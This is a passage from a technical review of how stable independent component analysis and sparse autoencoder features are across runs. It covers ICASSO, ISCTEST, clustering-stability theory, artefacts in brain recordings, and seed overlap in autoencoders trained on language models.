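These figures assume that every direction is equally likely. A real network's activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and two dictionaries concentrated in those directions will be more similar than the calculation predicts. Uncentred data can raise the cosines further. The figures in the table are therefore a lower limit for an autoencoder's chance level, and a better estimate must be calculated from the data.

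In ICASSO, an Iq of 0.8 rules out pure chance if the cluster is large enough. For a cluster of 15 estimates, one from each run, a score of 0.8 requires an average correlation of at least 0.79 between different estimates. This is well above the 0.48 expected for the best match among 20 unrelated components. However, exceeding the chance level is only weak evidence of stability, because the two freely rotating components also exceed it.

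### A significance test for recurring components

In Hyvärinen's ISCTEST, a component is significant if it appears in a sufficiently similar form in at least two separately analysed data sets. The test calculates the required similarity from the chance level.

The program can compare either the columns of the mixing matrix or the component signals. Hyvärinen recommends comparing the columns for EEG and MEG, where they are patterns across the sensors. Comparing the signals suits most fMRI analyses, in which each component is a map of the brain.

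The null hypothesis is that whitening worked, but ICA returned a random rotation of the whitened data for each person. According to Hyvärinen and Ramkumar, this covers two possibilities: the algorithm failed completely, or the people's brains have nothing in common. For the mixing matrix, the distribution of chance similarities follows exactly from this assumption. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar (2011), in *Testing in unsupervised learning (ICA, really), with applications to brain imaging*, show that if γ is the similarity of two columns and d the number of dimensions, then

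t = γ√(d − 1) / √(1 − γ²)

follows a Student's t-distribution with d − 1 degrees of freedom.

Suppose ten recordings have 20 components each. The recordings form 45 pairs, and testing the best match of each of the 20 components in every pair takes 900 tests. To keep the probability of even one false cluster below 5%, each test must use a significance level of 0.05/900. Each best match is the highest of 20 similarities, so a single similarity needs a p-value below about 0.000003, which corresponds to a similarity of about 0.83. With 48 components per recording, there are more tests, but the required similarity falls to about 0.65 because chance matches are weaker in 48 dimensions.

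The same reasoning gives a threshold of only about 0.23 for two autoencoders with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar suggested in 2011 that their approach could work for unsupervised learning in general. One would split the data into parts, learn features on each part and compare the features on the unit sphere, where a random direction is well defined.

Comparing brain maps is harder because neighbouring points in a map have similar values and each map contains measurement noise. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar therefore estimate the chance level from the data. They square the similarity of every pair of components from different people, average the squares, and use the inverse of that average as an effective dimension, ñ. If the average is 1/300, chance similarities behave as they would in 300 dimensions. Real matches raise the average, which makes ñ smaller and the test stricter.

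Hyvärinen and Ramkumar found that ñ is typically in the hundreds. If ñ were 300 for ten people with 48 components each, a similarity of about 0.29 would be significant, even though two such maps share only about 8% of their variance. A significant result shows that two components are more alike than expected by chance, but not that they are nearly the same.

The test controls both the probability of reporting any cluster that does not exist and the share of components wrongly added to existing clusters. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar consider the second error less serious, and they measure it by counting wrongly added components rather than wrong links between components. For example, if a single link adds one wrong component to a true cluster of ten, which has 45 links, the error rate is 1 in 11 when counting components but only 1 in 46 when counting links.

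In simulations, the test's error rates mostly stayed within these limits. Hyvärinen and Ramkumar simulated maps for 12 people with 40 components each. In the basic version, half of the people shared 20 components. With both limits set to 10%, the share of trials with false clusters was about 10% in many cases and up to 15% when the noise contained many extreme values. The share of wrongly added components was always clearly below 10%. In a separate simulation of the test for the mixing matrix, both error rates stayed below the chosen 5%.

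They then analysed ten-minute fMRI recordings of ten people at rest. They varied the error limits and the number of components, and compared single with complete linkage.

| Components per person | Error limits | Linkage | Clusters found | Share of all components in a cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 5% | Complete | 18 | 30% |
| 48 | 5% | Complete | 36 | 31% |
| 48 | 1% | Complete | 34 | 28% |
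| 48 | 5% | Single | 25 | 36% |
| 75 | 5% | Complete | 93 | 49% |

Making the error limits five times stricter removed only two clusters, but increasing the number of components per person from 25 to 75 produced five times as many clusters. There were more clusters (93) than components per person (75) because each cluster contained components from only about four people. Single linkage gave fewer, larger clusters, some of them quite mixed.

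Components rarely appeared in more than half of the participants. This may reflect real differences between people, but Hyvärinen and Ramkumar point out that it could also result from the randomness of ICA. If each run returns only some of the possible components, two people may share a component that ICA finds in only one of them. Since two people are enough for a significant cluster, a report should also give the number of people in each cluster, which is easy to check in ISCTEST's output. In an example from Hyvärinen's (2011) *Code for Testing Independent Components (Old version, Sep 2011)*, the output row 5, 3, 4, 0 stands for a cluster with component 5 of the first person, component 3 of the second, component 4 of the third and none from the fourth.

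ISCTEST needs one ordinary ICA run per data set and cannot use ICASSO's output. This is probably because its null hypothesis describes each set of components as a rotation, whereas ICASSO's centrotypes may be correlated. Researchers who want both kinds of evidence have to run the two analyses separately.

### Choosing the number of components by their stability

If the number of components affects the verdict this strongly, stability might also help to choose it. In 2017, Kairov and colleagues proposed a method for this called the maximally stable transcriptome dimension, named after the gene-activity data it was designed for. Banerjee, Chattopadhyay and Chattopadhyay (2021), in *Investigation of the Effect of Bars on the Properties of Spiral Galaxies*, applied it to 48 measured properties of 26,089 galaxies:

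1. Choose a range for the number of components, M. Here it was 2 to 40.
2. For each M, reduce the data to M dimensions with PCA and run FastICA 100 times from random starts.
3. Group the 100 × M estimates into M clusters, as ICASSO does, and calculate the Iq of each cluster and the average over all clusters.
4. Approximate the resulting stability profile with two straight lines and choose the M at which they cross.

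The lines crossed at 14 components. Reaching this answer took 3,900 runs of FastICA.

The procedure is more systematic than looking for a knee by eye, but it returns a number even if stability declines smoothly and no value of M stands out, because any two lines that are not parallel cross somewhere. Plotting the whole profile shows whether there is a clear bend. The average can also hide a few very unstable components among many stable ones. Only the starting points changed between runs, so the profile measures algorithmic reliability, not sampling error, which was probably a smaller concern with so many galaxies.

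The number of clusters is a separate choice, and the indices used to make it can disagree widely. Three of the indices that Himberg and Hyvärinen tried gave 9, 12 and 21 clusters for the same 300 estimates.

### Different algorithms and numbers of runs

*Comparing the reliability of different ICA algorithms for fMRI analysis* tested how much Iq depends on the algorithm and the number of runs. The data came from two people, one receiving electrical stimulation and the other moving or imagining moving a foot. The researchers extracted 12 components from the first recording and 8 from the second. They applied ICASSO to four algorithms that depend on random starts, using 10 to 100 runs in steps of 10.

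The number of runs had no significant effect on Iq for any algorithm. The table shows the results for the stimulation data, with the median Iq taken from the number of runs that gave the highest median. The third column shows how many of the 120 clusters from ten ICASSO analyses differed in size from the number of runs. The last column compares the final components of each algorithm with those of infomax.

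| Algorithm | Median Iq | Clusters of the wrong size | Median correlation with infomax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infomax | 0.984 | 0 | – |
| EVD | 0.967 | 2 | 0.52 |
| FastICA | 0.952 | 21 | 0.997 |
| COMBI | 0.919 | 48 | 0.99 |

All four medians are well above 0.8 and do not differ significantly, but the cluster sizes differ greatly. In nearly a fifth of the FastICA clusters, some runs contributed either no estimate or more than one.

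Complete ICASSO analyses did not always agree with each other either. When the researchers compared the FastICA analysis with the highest median Iq to the other nine, five components had a best match below 0.9, and the lowest was 0.005. For infomax, no match was below 0.97. In the COMBI results, a poor match meant that one component resembled two in the other analysis while another resembled none. ICASSO can produce such duplicates because it takes its final components from different runs. The study does not mention ignoring signs in this comparison, so flipped signs might also explain some of the low values.

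Components with a high Iq under one algorithm may not match those from another. EVD's components were very repeatable, but half of them had a correlation of no more than 0.52 with their best match from infomax. At least one of the two algorithms must therefore have repeatedly returned components that differ from the true sources.

The researchers recommend infomax with ten runs. Ten runs may be enough for a good centrotype when nearly all runs agree, but they give only a rough estimate of how often a component appears. A component that appears in 90% of runs has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of appearing in all ten, so it often looks perfectly consistent. With 50 runs, the chance falls to 0.5%. The study used only two people, and it changed only the starting points, so its recommendation does not extend to tests that resample the data.

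### Four complete ICASSO analyses of the same recordings

Even hundreds of runs may not make the final result repeatable. Pelzer, Sharma and Florin (2024), in *Data‐driven MEG analysis to extract fMRI resting‐state networks*, recorded 23 men at rest with both MEG and fMRI to find which frequency of brain activity corresponds to each fMRI network. They split the MEG signals into five frequency bands, applied ICA to the changing strength of the signal in each band, and looked for the component that best matched each network.

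Pelzer and colleagues used ICASSO with 500 random starts per band and ran the whole analysis four times. The correlations with the fMRI networks varied so much between repetitions that different bands gave the best match. They conclude that assigning a network to a band on this basis seems arbitrary, and suggest that this variability may partly explain why earlier studies linked the same network to different frequencies.

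There are two possible explanations, and both may apply. One is that the components were unstable. When estimates are spread over a plane, the tree can divide them at a different angle in each analysis, which also moves the centrotypes. Adding runs fills the plane more evenly but does not favour any particular boundary.

Choosing the best-matching band also exaggerates small differences between bands. In a separate test that resampled the participants, the average correlation between the ICA components and the fMRI networks was only 0.24, even with the best band for each network. For two of the seven networks, the choice of band had no significant effect. When several bands match almost equally well, a small change in one component can change which band is selected. An analysis with fairly stable components can therefore still give an unstable answer to the researchers' question. The remedy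 is to repeat the whole analysis, including the final selection, and report how often each answer comes up.

### What a stability report should state

Published descriptions are often too brief for readers to judge how stable the components were. *Abnormal dynamic functional connectivity changes correlated with non-motor symptoms of Parkinson's disease* reports 100 ICASSO runs and says that "80% similarity was selected", which could refer to Iq or to the similarity between estimates. *Altered dynamic functional connectivity in adults with rural left-behind experience* also used 100 runs, but its description of the analysis says only that the 20 components had high stability, without giving a value. The equivalent passage in *Diverse adolescents' transcendent thinking predicts young adult psychosocial outcomes* is more informative because it names the algorithm and reports 20 components, 20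 runs with different starting values, and a lowest Iq above 0.96.

Besides the scores, a full report should state what changed between runs and, if the data changed, whether the unit was a time point, a trial or a person. It should give the number of dimensions, components and clusters, how the researchers chose them, and how many runs failed to converge or were left out. For each component, it should give the Iq, the number of different runs in the cluster and the similarity to the nearest other cluster, which would reveal two components that rotate into each other. It should also include the components that failed, the reason for the threshold, and whether the researchers set it before seeing the scores.

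For sparse autoencoders, the equivalent details are the numbers of features and dimensions, the matching rule, whether the cosines are signed, and the best match expected by chance.

A report on an EEG analysis could fit most of this into a few sentences:

> We reduced the data to 20 dimensions and ran infomax 100 times with 20 components, each time from a new random start and on a new bootstrap resample of the trials. All runs converged. Of the 20 clusters, 14 met the criteria we had set in advance, an Iq above 0.9 and estimates from at least 95 different runs. No two of these 14 clusters had an average similarity above 0.2. The supplement lists the other six. A second set of 100 runs gave the same 14 components, with correlations of at least 0.97. The best match between unrelated components had a correlation of about 0.5.

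## Whether a stable component is more likely to be genuine

In the sample report above, 14 components recurred in nearly every run. To judge whether they are genuine, the analyst also needs to know how often spurious components recur. The answer will depend on what "genuine" means, because a component can be genuine in one sense but not another.

### What genuine can mean

A component can be genuine in the sense that it matches a true source, one of the signals that produced the data. The digital watch in Himberg and Hyvärinen's MEG recording was a true source because it added its own signal. But neuroscientists are usually looking for sources of scientific interest, and for them the watch is a nuisance.

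Researchers who study neural networks often call a component genuine if the network uses its direction, so that changing the activations along that direction changes the output. A direction can match a true source even if the network doesn't use it. For instance, a language model's activations might contain a trace of the text's length even if no later layer depends on it.

What counts as an error depends on what "genuine" means. ICASSO's high rank for the watch correctly marked it as a true source but did not help find brain activity.

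### Why disagreement is a reason for doubt

Suppose ten runs each return 20 components, and no two runs return the same set, even after allowing for order, sign and scale. If the data have only one decomposition into 20 independent sources, at most one of the ten runs found it, so an analyst who picks a run at random has at most a 10% chance of picking the right one. This is true for any algorithm and any cause of the disagreement.

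The argument applies to whole decompositions, not to every component in them. If the runs share 18 components and differ in two, only those two are in doubt. Even those two may span the same plane in every run, in which case the plane can be real although the directions of the two components within it are arbitrary. The two components that contained the mother's heartbeat in the recording that Stögbauer and colleagues analysed spanned such a plane.

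Two runs can also differ without contradicting each other, because if there are more sources than components, each run may return a different selection of true sources. *Stable Meta-Networks, Noise, and Artifacts in the Human Connectome*, the fMRI study that resampled 1,084 people, gives an example, though it changed the number of components instead of the seed. With two or three components, none resembled the somatomotor network, a set of brain regions involved in movement and touch. With four, one component matched a published map of the network with a correlation of 0.56.

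The network was already in the data. The researchers went back to two components, subtracted the more stable one from the data and ran ICA again. After three rounds, they had a component that correlated with the map at 0.51.

A poorly chosen number of components can also make real structure look unstable. Suppose a network is close to splitting into a left and a right half. ICA finds the whole network in some resamples and the halves in others, so the estimates in the cluster are less alike and the cluster's quality index, Iq, falls. To correct for this, the same study averaged each component's Iq with those of its best matches at the next lower and next higher number of components. The lowest scores rose, but this is weak evidence that the number of components had made them low, because averaging the lowest scores with almost any others would raise them.

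A true source may be found in only a few runs because few random starts lead to it. If one start in 20 does, 50 runs will find the source 2.5 times on average, with an 8% chance of missing it completely. A rule that keeps only components found in at least half of the runs would almost certainly discard it.

### How much stability should raise confidence

How strongly stability suggests that a component is genuine depends on how often spurious components are also stable. In an invented example, 40 of 100 components match true sources and 60 are spurious. If 90% of the true ones are stable, there are 36 stable true components.

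If 30% of the spurious components are also stable, there are 18 stable spurious components, and a stable component matches a true source with probability 36/(36 + 18) = 0.67. If only 5% of the spurious components are stable, there are three, and the probability is 36/(36 + 3) = 0.92. The table adds two other cases and the corresponding probability for an unstable component.

| Share of true sources that are stable | Share of spurious components that are stable | Probability that a stable component is true | Probability that an unstable component is true |
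|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 5% | 0.92 | 0.07 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 5% | 0.87 | 0.26 |

In the first two rows, the share of spurious components that are stable greatly affects how likely a stable component is to be genuine, but hardly affects how likely an unstable one is. Doubting an unstable component is therefore safe as long as true sources are nearly always stable. The last row shows a case where they are not. In the third row, stability gives no information about whether a component is genuine.

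Bayes' rule is easier to apply with odds. The odds that a component is true start at 40 to 60. Finding that it is stable multiplies them by 0.9/0.3 = 3, which gives odds of 2 to 1, or the probability of 0.67 in the first row. The starting odds matter as much as the multiplier. If only 10 of the 100 components were true, perhaps because the analyst asked for far too many, the probability that a stable component is true would be only 0.25.

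More runs give a more precise estimate of a component's stability, but they do not solve this problem, because a spurious component with a lasting cause will keep reappearing however many runs are added. The simulations of Meinecke and colleagues give some support for a useful multiplier, since bootstrap variance rose with the true error, but the simulated signals fitted the ICA model better than most real data do.

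### Wrong answers that repeat exactly

PCA returns the same directions every time it is run on the same data, and these directions can also pass a bootstrap test without matching the sources. In the earlier example, two evenly spread sources have mixing matrix columns of (2, 2) and (3, 1), which lie at 45° and 18° to the horizontal axis. The recordings have variances of 13 and 5 and a covariance of 7, so the first principal component lies at 30°, between the two sources and about 12° from the nearer one.

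The variances along the two principal components are about 17.1 and 0.9. Because these variances differ so much, a new sample of 5,000 points typically rotates the first component by little more than a tenth of a degree. Its direction is therefore almost perfectly stable under both restarts and resampling, but it corresponds to neither source.

Some ICA algorithms have no random step. *Consistent Distribution-Free Affine-Invariant Tests for the Validity of Independent Component Models* (Hallin, Meintanis and Nordhausen, 2024) describes two of them, FOBI and JADE. FOBI whitens the data, computes a covariance matrix that weights each data point by its squared distance from the origin, and returns the eigenvectors of that matrix. For n independent sources, the eigenvalue of source i is proportional to κᵢ + n + 2, where κᵢ is its excess kurtosis. FOBI can therefore separate two sources only if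 their kurtosis differs.

If two speakers have equal kurtosis, chance makes one eigenvalue slightly larger than the other in any finite sample. FOBI then returns the same pair of directions on every run. Resampling reveals this error because the small difference between the eigenvalues changes from one resample to the next, but it cannot reveal the error of PCA, which would remain even with unlimited data.

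### What clustering theory proves about stability

The most thorough theory of what stability can show comes from clustering, the division of data points into groups. The k-means algorithm places k centres to minimise the average squared distance from each point to its nearest centre. Many users try several values of k and keep the one whose results change least between samples, assuming that the wrong number of clusters will give unstable results.

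Ben-David, von Luxburg and Pál, in *A Sober Look at Clustering Stability* (2006), showed that this assumption often fails. They measure stability by the average distance between the clusterings of two independent samples, and call an algorithm stable if this distance approaches zero as the samples grow. They prove that an algorithm that always finds the best solution for its sample is stable whenever the function it minimises has a unique minimum for the whole population, whether or not the number of clusters, k, is correct.

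One of their examples has two groups of points, spread evenly over the intervals from 0 to 4 and from 12 to 16. The correct number of clusters is two, so if the user asks for three, the algorithm has to split one of the intervals. If each interval contains half of the population, centres at 2, 13 and 15 are exactly as good as centres at 1, 3 and 14, so the interval that gets split changes from sample to sample.

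If the left interval instead contains 49% of the population and the right one 51%, splitting the right interval is slightly better, so the minimum is unique. A version of k-means that always finds the best solution would split the right interval in about 55% of samples of 100 points, but in practically all samples of 100,000. The result is therefore stable with large samples, even though three is still the wrong number of clusters.

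The proof uses the fact that, with enough data, the best solution for the sample is nearly optimal for the population. If every nearly optimal solution is close to the unique best one, two samples must give similar results. Ben-David and colleagues also prove a partial converse, that the algorithm is unstable if a symmetry of the data turns each best solution into a different one. They conclude that stability reflects the symmetry of the data, which may be unrelated to the number of clusters.

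The same reasoning applies to ICA, with non-Gaussianity in place of squared distance. If one set of directions is clearly the least Gaussian, ICA will find it consistently across large samples, whether or not the data are a mixture of independent sources. In Wei's example, where the global maximum was the mixture halfway between two sources, more data would make the runs return that mixture more consistently.

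### What stability can still detect

Von Luxburg, who helped prove the theorem, later took a more favourable view. In *Clustering stability* (2010), she regards the negative result as partly an artefact of assuming that the algorithm always finds the global optimum. Real k-means starts from random centres and often gets stuck in a local optimum, which is annoying for users but makes wrong values of k easier to detect.

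The supporting proof concerns two well-separated Gaussian groups on a line. If k-means starts with two centres, one in each group, it ends with one centre near the middle of each. If it starts with three, at least one in each group, the extra centre generally stays in the group where it began. The algorithm then splits one group in about half of runs and the other group in the rest. The split varies even with unlimited data, because it depends on where the centres start and not on the sample.

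Von Luxburg calls such moves between optima "jumping" and small shifts of a single optimum between samples "jittering". In ICA terms, jumping lowers algorithmic reliability and jittering lowers statistical reliability. Von Luxburg expects jumping to have the larger effect and to be more informative about k.

Clustering can give stable or unstable results when the number of clusters is too small. In one simulation, k-means divided points from three Gaussian groups into two clusters. When the groups were equally large, it almost always merged the same two. When one group contained 60% of the points, it sometimes merged one pair and sometimes another.

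This defence of stability holds only if the groups are compact and well separated, and number about ten rather than a hundred. An ICA with 75 components is well outside this range, and von Luxburg left open whether the principle extends to algorithms very different from k-means. Ben-David and von Luxburg (2008) showed that, without strong assumptions about the data, there can be no guaranteed limit on the gap between the stability measured in a finite sample and the true stability.

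### Spikes and bumps

Small samples produce a kind of spurious component that is easy to recognise in a plot. *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA* (Särelä and Vigário, 2003; see also their 1999 work with Hyvärinen) describes components that are nearly flat except for a single spike, and others with a single broad bump. Spikes appear when there are too few samples or too much noise. The earlier example in 100 dimensions, where one data point gave its own direction a kurtosis of about 5, produces such a spike.

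Bumps occur in data whose power falls with frequency roughly as 1/f, as in many brain recordings. Neighbouring samples in such data are similar, so if the signal is large along some direction at one moment, it is also large along that direction just before and after. Särelä and Vigário consider bumps the more severe problem and argue that the strict ICA model cannot solve it. One likely reason is that sampling a slow signal more often adds data points but little independent information.

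Restarting the algorithm on the same data does not expose either kind of component, because the spike or bump is still there. Resampling single time points with replacement exposes a spike but not a bump, because nearly every resample still contains some of the bump's samples. Resampling whole trials or long blocks exposes both. About 18 of 50 such resamples will lack the trial that contains the bump, so the component can recur in at most about 60% of runs.

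Iq alone may not show this, because the 32 or so resamples that contain the bump can give almost identical estimates and form a tight cluster.

Measuring each component's kurtosis on data that the run did not use helps to show more directly whether the component is genuine. The direction whose kurtosis of 5 comes from a single data point would have a kurtosis near zero on a new sample. A correctly estimated source with a Laplace distribution would still have a kurtosis of about 3, even if only a few starting points led to it.

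### Artefacts in recordings of 1,084 people

More data reduces chance effects, but it can make real artefacts more stable. *Stable Meta-Networks* used 1,200 brain images from each of 1,084 people, with known noise already removed. It extracted up to 300 components, with 50 bootstrap resamples of the participants for each number of components. The median Iq stayed above 0.95 throughout, and the mean stayed above 0.9 until 270 components.

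Artefacts remained among the components. With 30 components, one followed the brain's white matter, and with 50, one followed the fluid around the brain. Neither was the neural activity the researchers were looking for. At higher numbers, some components consisted of isolated streaks, rarely more than three voxels (the small cubes that make up a brain image) wide and about ten long. The streaks ran in the direction the scanner recorded its slices. Most were scattered throughout the brain, but there were two concentrations in regions where fMRI is prone to magnetic distortion.

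*Stable Meta-Networks* gives no separate scores for the artefacts, so it does not show that they were as stable as the brain networks. Every component scored significantly above chance, but the test compared the clusters with randomly assigned ones, whose Iq would be close to zero. The direct evidence that artefacts can be very stable comes from smaller studies. Power-line interference formed one of the tightest clusters in a RELICA recording, and eye movements ranked first in Himberg and Hyvärinen's test.

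Resampling participants can expose only artifacts that differ between them. If the same type of scanner distorts the same region in everyone, every resample contains the distortion. Leaving out participants also keeps every voxel, and voxels are the data points in spatial ICA. A spike at one location can therefore survive the resampling, although leaving out that location would expose it.

"Genuine" has to be defined before applying Bayes' rule, because the definition determines how these artefacts are classified. Power-line interference is a true source, so a stable component that captures it is genuine if the aim is to find true sources. If the aim is to find brain activity, that component is spurious and raises the proportion of spurious components that are stable.

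### Stability as a minimum requirement

In *Stability*, the statistician Bin Yu (2013) argues more generally that a reproducible result must at least hold under reasonable changes to the data and the model. On this view, stability is necessary but not sufficient for a scientific conclusion, which fits the asymmetry in the Bayes example.

The main example in *Stability* is a set of models that predict a person's fMRI signals from the films they are watching. Each model selects a few visual features by lasso regression, which sets most coefficients to zero. The models predicted well, but the selected features were too unstable to interpret. When Yu's group chose the strength of the selection partly by stability, the models used 60% fewer features and lost only 1.3% of their predictive performance across more than 2,000 voxels. Good predictions had not been enough to identify the features that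 mattered, and a low reconstruction error is similarly weak evidence that the individual atoms of a dictionary are genuine.

Yu also points out that stability has no meaning until the researcher specifies what changes. Some changes are easy to justify, such as shortening a two-hour scan by ten minutes. The choice between the two lengths is a matter of judgement, so a conclusion should not depend on it.

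Choices in the analysis are also worth varying, though ICASSO keeps them fixed. *Stable Meta-Networks* first reduced the data to two dimensions, extracted two components, and got two large brain networks. When it reduced the data to 30 dimensions and still extracted two components, it got two unrelated ones, centred partly on fluid. A high Iq at either setting would not have shown that the components depended on the number of dimensions.

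The table lists some spurious components and the checks that can detect them. An artefact counts as spurious here if the aim is to find brain activity.

| Spurious component | Survives restarts? | Survives resampling of trials? | What can expose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spike or bump | Usually | No | Kurtosis on new data |
| FOBI's axes for two sources with equal kurtosis | Yes | No | An algorithm that uses other properties of the signals |
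| Principal component between two sources | Yes | Yes | A test of independence |
| Artefact present in every trial | Yes | Yes | Different equipment, or its location and spectrum |

### Estimating how often spurious components are stable

Analysts rarely know what share of spurious components pass a stability test, but they can estimate part of it. Von Luxburg describes a common correction in clustering, where the analyst runs the complete procedure on data without clusters and compares the stability scores. Shuffling each variable separately is one way to create such data.

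To estimate how often components that arise by chance are stable, ICA can be run on artificial Gaussian data with the same covariance as the recording. ICA has no correct axes to find in such data, so all of the components arise by chance. If 6 of 20 pass the stability test, about 30% of chance components are stable. The artificial data should also have the same power spectrum as the recording, or the estimate will include too few of the spurious components shaped like bumps. Shuffling each channel of the recording would not work, because it makes the channels independent of each other. Each channel would then be a true source, which ICA could recover if it were non-Gaussian.

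This control does not cover artefacts or a systematically wrong model, so the true share may be higher. For sparse autoencoders, a network with random weights can serve as a similar control.

### Testing whether the ICA model fits

ICA assumes that the data are a mixture of independent sources. If they are not, ICA cannot return a complete set of independent sources, however stable its components are. Hallin and colleagues developed a formal test of this assumption. They found only one earlier test of the complete model, from 2017, and its result depended on the order of the components, which is arbitrary.

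Their test uses characteristic functions, which describe the whole distribution of a variable. The characteristic function of a component z is the average of exp(itz) for each real number t, where i is the square root of −1. If the components are independent, their joint characteristic function equals the product of the individual ones. The test first estimates the components with an algorithm such as FOBI, JADE or FastICA. It then squares the difference between the joint function and the product at each value of t and adds up the results, giving some values of t more weight than others.

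To decide whether the total is too large, the test shuffles the values of each component separately. This breaks any dependence between the components but keeps each one's distribution. If the total for the original data is larger than almost all the totals from shuffled data, the test rejects the model.

The test checks all components together, which is stricter than checking them in pairs. Suppose you toss two fair coins and record whether they match. Any two of these three results are independent, but any two together determine the third. Stögbauer and colleagues also require low mutual information both within every pair of components and among all components together.

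Components can pass the independence test without being true sources. Two Gaussian noises pass because they are independent at every angle, but their axes are arbitrary. Independence and uniqueness therefore need separate checks, and stability is evidence only of uniqueness. A pair of components is most likely to mislead an analyst when its mutual information has a sharp minimum well above zero. The sharp minimum makes the axes repeatable, but the components depend on each other, so they are not the independent sources that the model assumes.

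The test of Hallin and colleagues also assumes that the data points are independent of each other. Successive EEG samples are not, so applying the test directly to an EEG recording could give misleading results.

### Combining stability with other evidence

The strongest additional evidence uses information that ICA did not have. Examples are the timing of the music in the recording with music and silence, RELICA's model of a current source inside the head, and the maps of brain tissue in *Stable Meta-Networks*.

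Bayes' rule shows how much such a check can help. In the example with 36 true and 18 spurious stable components, suppose 80% of the true ones but only 10% of the spurious ones pass a second check. About 29 true components and 2 spurious ones remain, so the probability that a component is true rises from 0.67 to 0.94. The check also rejects about seven true components.

This calculation assumes that a stable spurious component is no more likely to pass the second check than an unstable spurious one. The second check adds less information if it shares a weakness with the first. For example, repeating the analysis with another ICA algorithm would not expose a scanner artefact, because a good algorithm should find the artefact again. The weak relation between RELICA's two scores suggests that its second score did add information.

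None of these checks shows that a system uses a component. Showing this requires an intervention, such as changing a network's activations along the component's direction and measuring the effect on its output. Researchers can do this with any feature of a sparse autoencoder but can rarely do the equivalent in a human brain.

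## How much sparse autoencoder features depend on the seed

Researchers used repeated runs to judge dictionaries long before anyone trained sparse autoencoders on language models. Some of the clearest early examples come from non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), a relative of sparse coding in which the atoms and codes cannot contain negative numbers.

### Choosing the size of a dictionary

In *Metagenes and molecular pattern discovery using matrix factorization* (2004), Brunet, Tamayo and colleagues applied NMF to the activity of thousands of genes in tumours. They approximated the table of measurements as a product WH. Each of the k columns of W is an atom, here a pattern of gene activity, and H contains the weight of every atom in every tumour. The algorithm starts from random values, so its answer can change from run to run.

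To choose k, they ran the algorithm 50 times for each value and, in each run, grouped the tumours by the atom with the largest weight. For each pair of tumours, they then calculated the share of runs in which the two were in the same group. If the grouping is stable, all these shares are close to 0 or 1.

For 34 medulloblastomas, a childhood brain tumour, the groupings were consistent across runs with two, three and five groups, but not with four or six. One of the five groups contained seven of the nine tumours of a known subtype that two other clustering methods had failed to separate. In a leukaemia data set, the groupings into two and three matched the known types of the disease. The grouping into four was also stable, but the biological meaning of the fourth group was unclear.

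*Stability-driven nonnegative matrix factorization to interpret spatial gene expression* (2016) used stability to choose the number of atoms (learned patterns) for images of gene activity in fruit fly embryos, which was 21. Correlations between genes within these patterns reproduced 10 of the 11 links in a well-studied gene network. *Unsupervised pattern identification in spatial gene expression atlas reveals mouse brain regions* later applied the method to mice. That paper's instability score is the average dissimilarity between all pairs of learned dictionaries, after Hungarian matching.

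Different runs can return the same complete dictionary when it has only 5 or 21 atoms. A sparse autoencoder has tens of thousands of features, and no two runs return exactly the same set, so researchers measure how many features recur or how similar the features are across runs.

### Nine runs on the same data

Paulo and Belrose trained TopK autoencoders on the output of the feedforward network in the sixth layer of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Each autoencoder had 32,768 features and was trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the starting weights differed, so the experiment measures algorithmic reliability.

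Paulo and Belrose ran the Hungarian algorithm twice for each pair of autoencoders, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 42% of the features were shared. EleutherAI, their research group, reported about 53% in a blog post on the same kind of comparison, so the exact share depends on the details.

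Chance cannot explain the shared features, because the best match among 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.15. Most pairs were either clearly similar or clearly different. The average similarity was 0.72 for features matched to the same partner by encoder and by decoder, and 0.33 for the others.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders to see whether the missing features appeared in other runs. About 35% of the features in a typical run had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of recurring in each run, independently of the others, only 0.58⁸, or about 1.3%, would have no match. The features must therefore differ greatly in how often they recur, which an average over all of them doesn't show.

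The share of features found in only one run fell slowly as the number of runs grew. A curve that levels off above zero fitted the results better than one that falls to zero, which suggests that some features would never recur, however many runs were added. But nine runs are few for such an extrapolation, and a feature that appears in one run out of a hundred would look the same as one that never recurs.

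### Dictionary size, sparsity and training length

The lowest overlap was on Llama 3 8B, a much larger language model, where two autoencoders with about 131,000 features each shared only 30% of them. Both the model and the number of features changed in this comparison, but the overlap also fell when Paulo and Belrose increased that number on Pythia alone.

Increasing k, the number of active features per token, also lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it. The effects of dictionary size and k are consistent with the uniqueness theorems for sparse coding, whose guarantees weaken when a dictionary has surplus atoms and require more data as k grows. The overlap was similar across the model's middle layers and lower in the early layers and the last layer.

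One suspected cause is feature absorption, in which a specific feature activates in place of a general one on some inputs. For example, a feature for words that start with L may not activate on "lion" because another feature already represents that word. Paulo and Belrose doubt that this is the main cause. Absorption gets worse with longer training and fewer active features, yet both changes increased the overlap between features from different seeds.

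They instead blame the many local optima of the training objective. In the final version of their paper, from 2026, they add that TopK may worsen the problem because it is discontinuous. When k is 32, a tiny change in the weights can move a feature from 33rd to 32nd place, and its activation then jumps from zero to its full value, whereas a ReLU activation rises gradually from zero.

Starting autoencoders from the same weights can also make their features agree. Another team matched features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, using autoencoders from Google DeepMind. DeepMind's researchers told Paulo and Belrose that they had started all of these autoencoders from the same seed, so the matches may depend partly on the shared seed.

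### Meaningful features that only one run finds

To check whether the unshared features were just noise, Paulo and Belrose had a larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, write a short explanation of each feature from 40 examples. The model then used the explanation to decide which of 200 new texts activated the feature. Half of the texts did, so guessing would score 0.5. The average score was 0.72.

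Features that recurred in more runs had higher explanation scores on average, but many features found in only one run also scored well. One of the unshared features responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865. The feature matched to it in the other run had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to characters inside longer words, often in foreign languages. Paulo and Belrose chose this pair to illustrate the contrast, so it is not typical.

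A high score means that a feature follows a pattern people can describe, but not that the language model uses the feature's direction. If the feature is missing from another run, the second autoencoder may still represent the same citations through several other features together.

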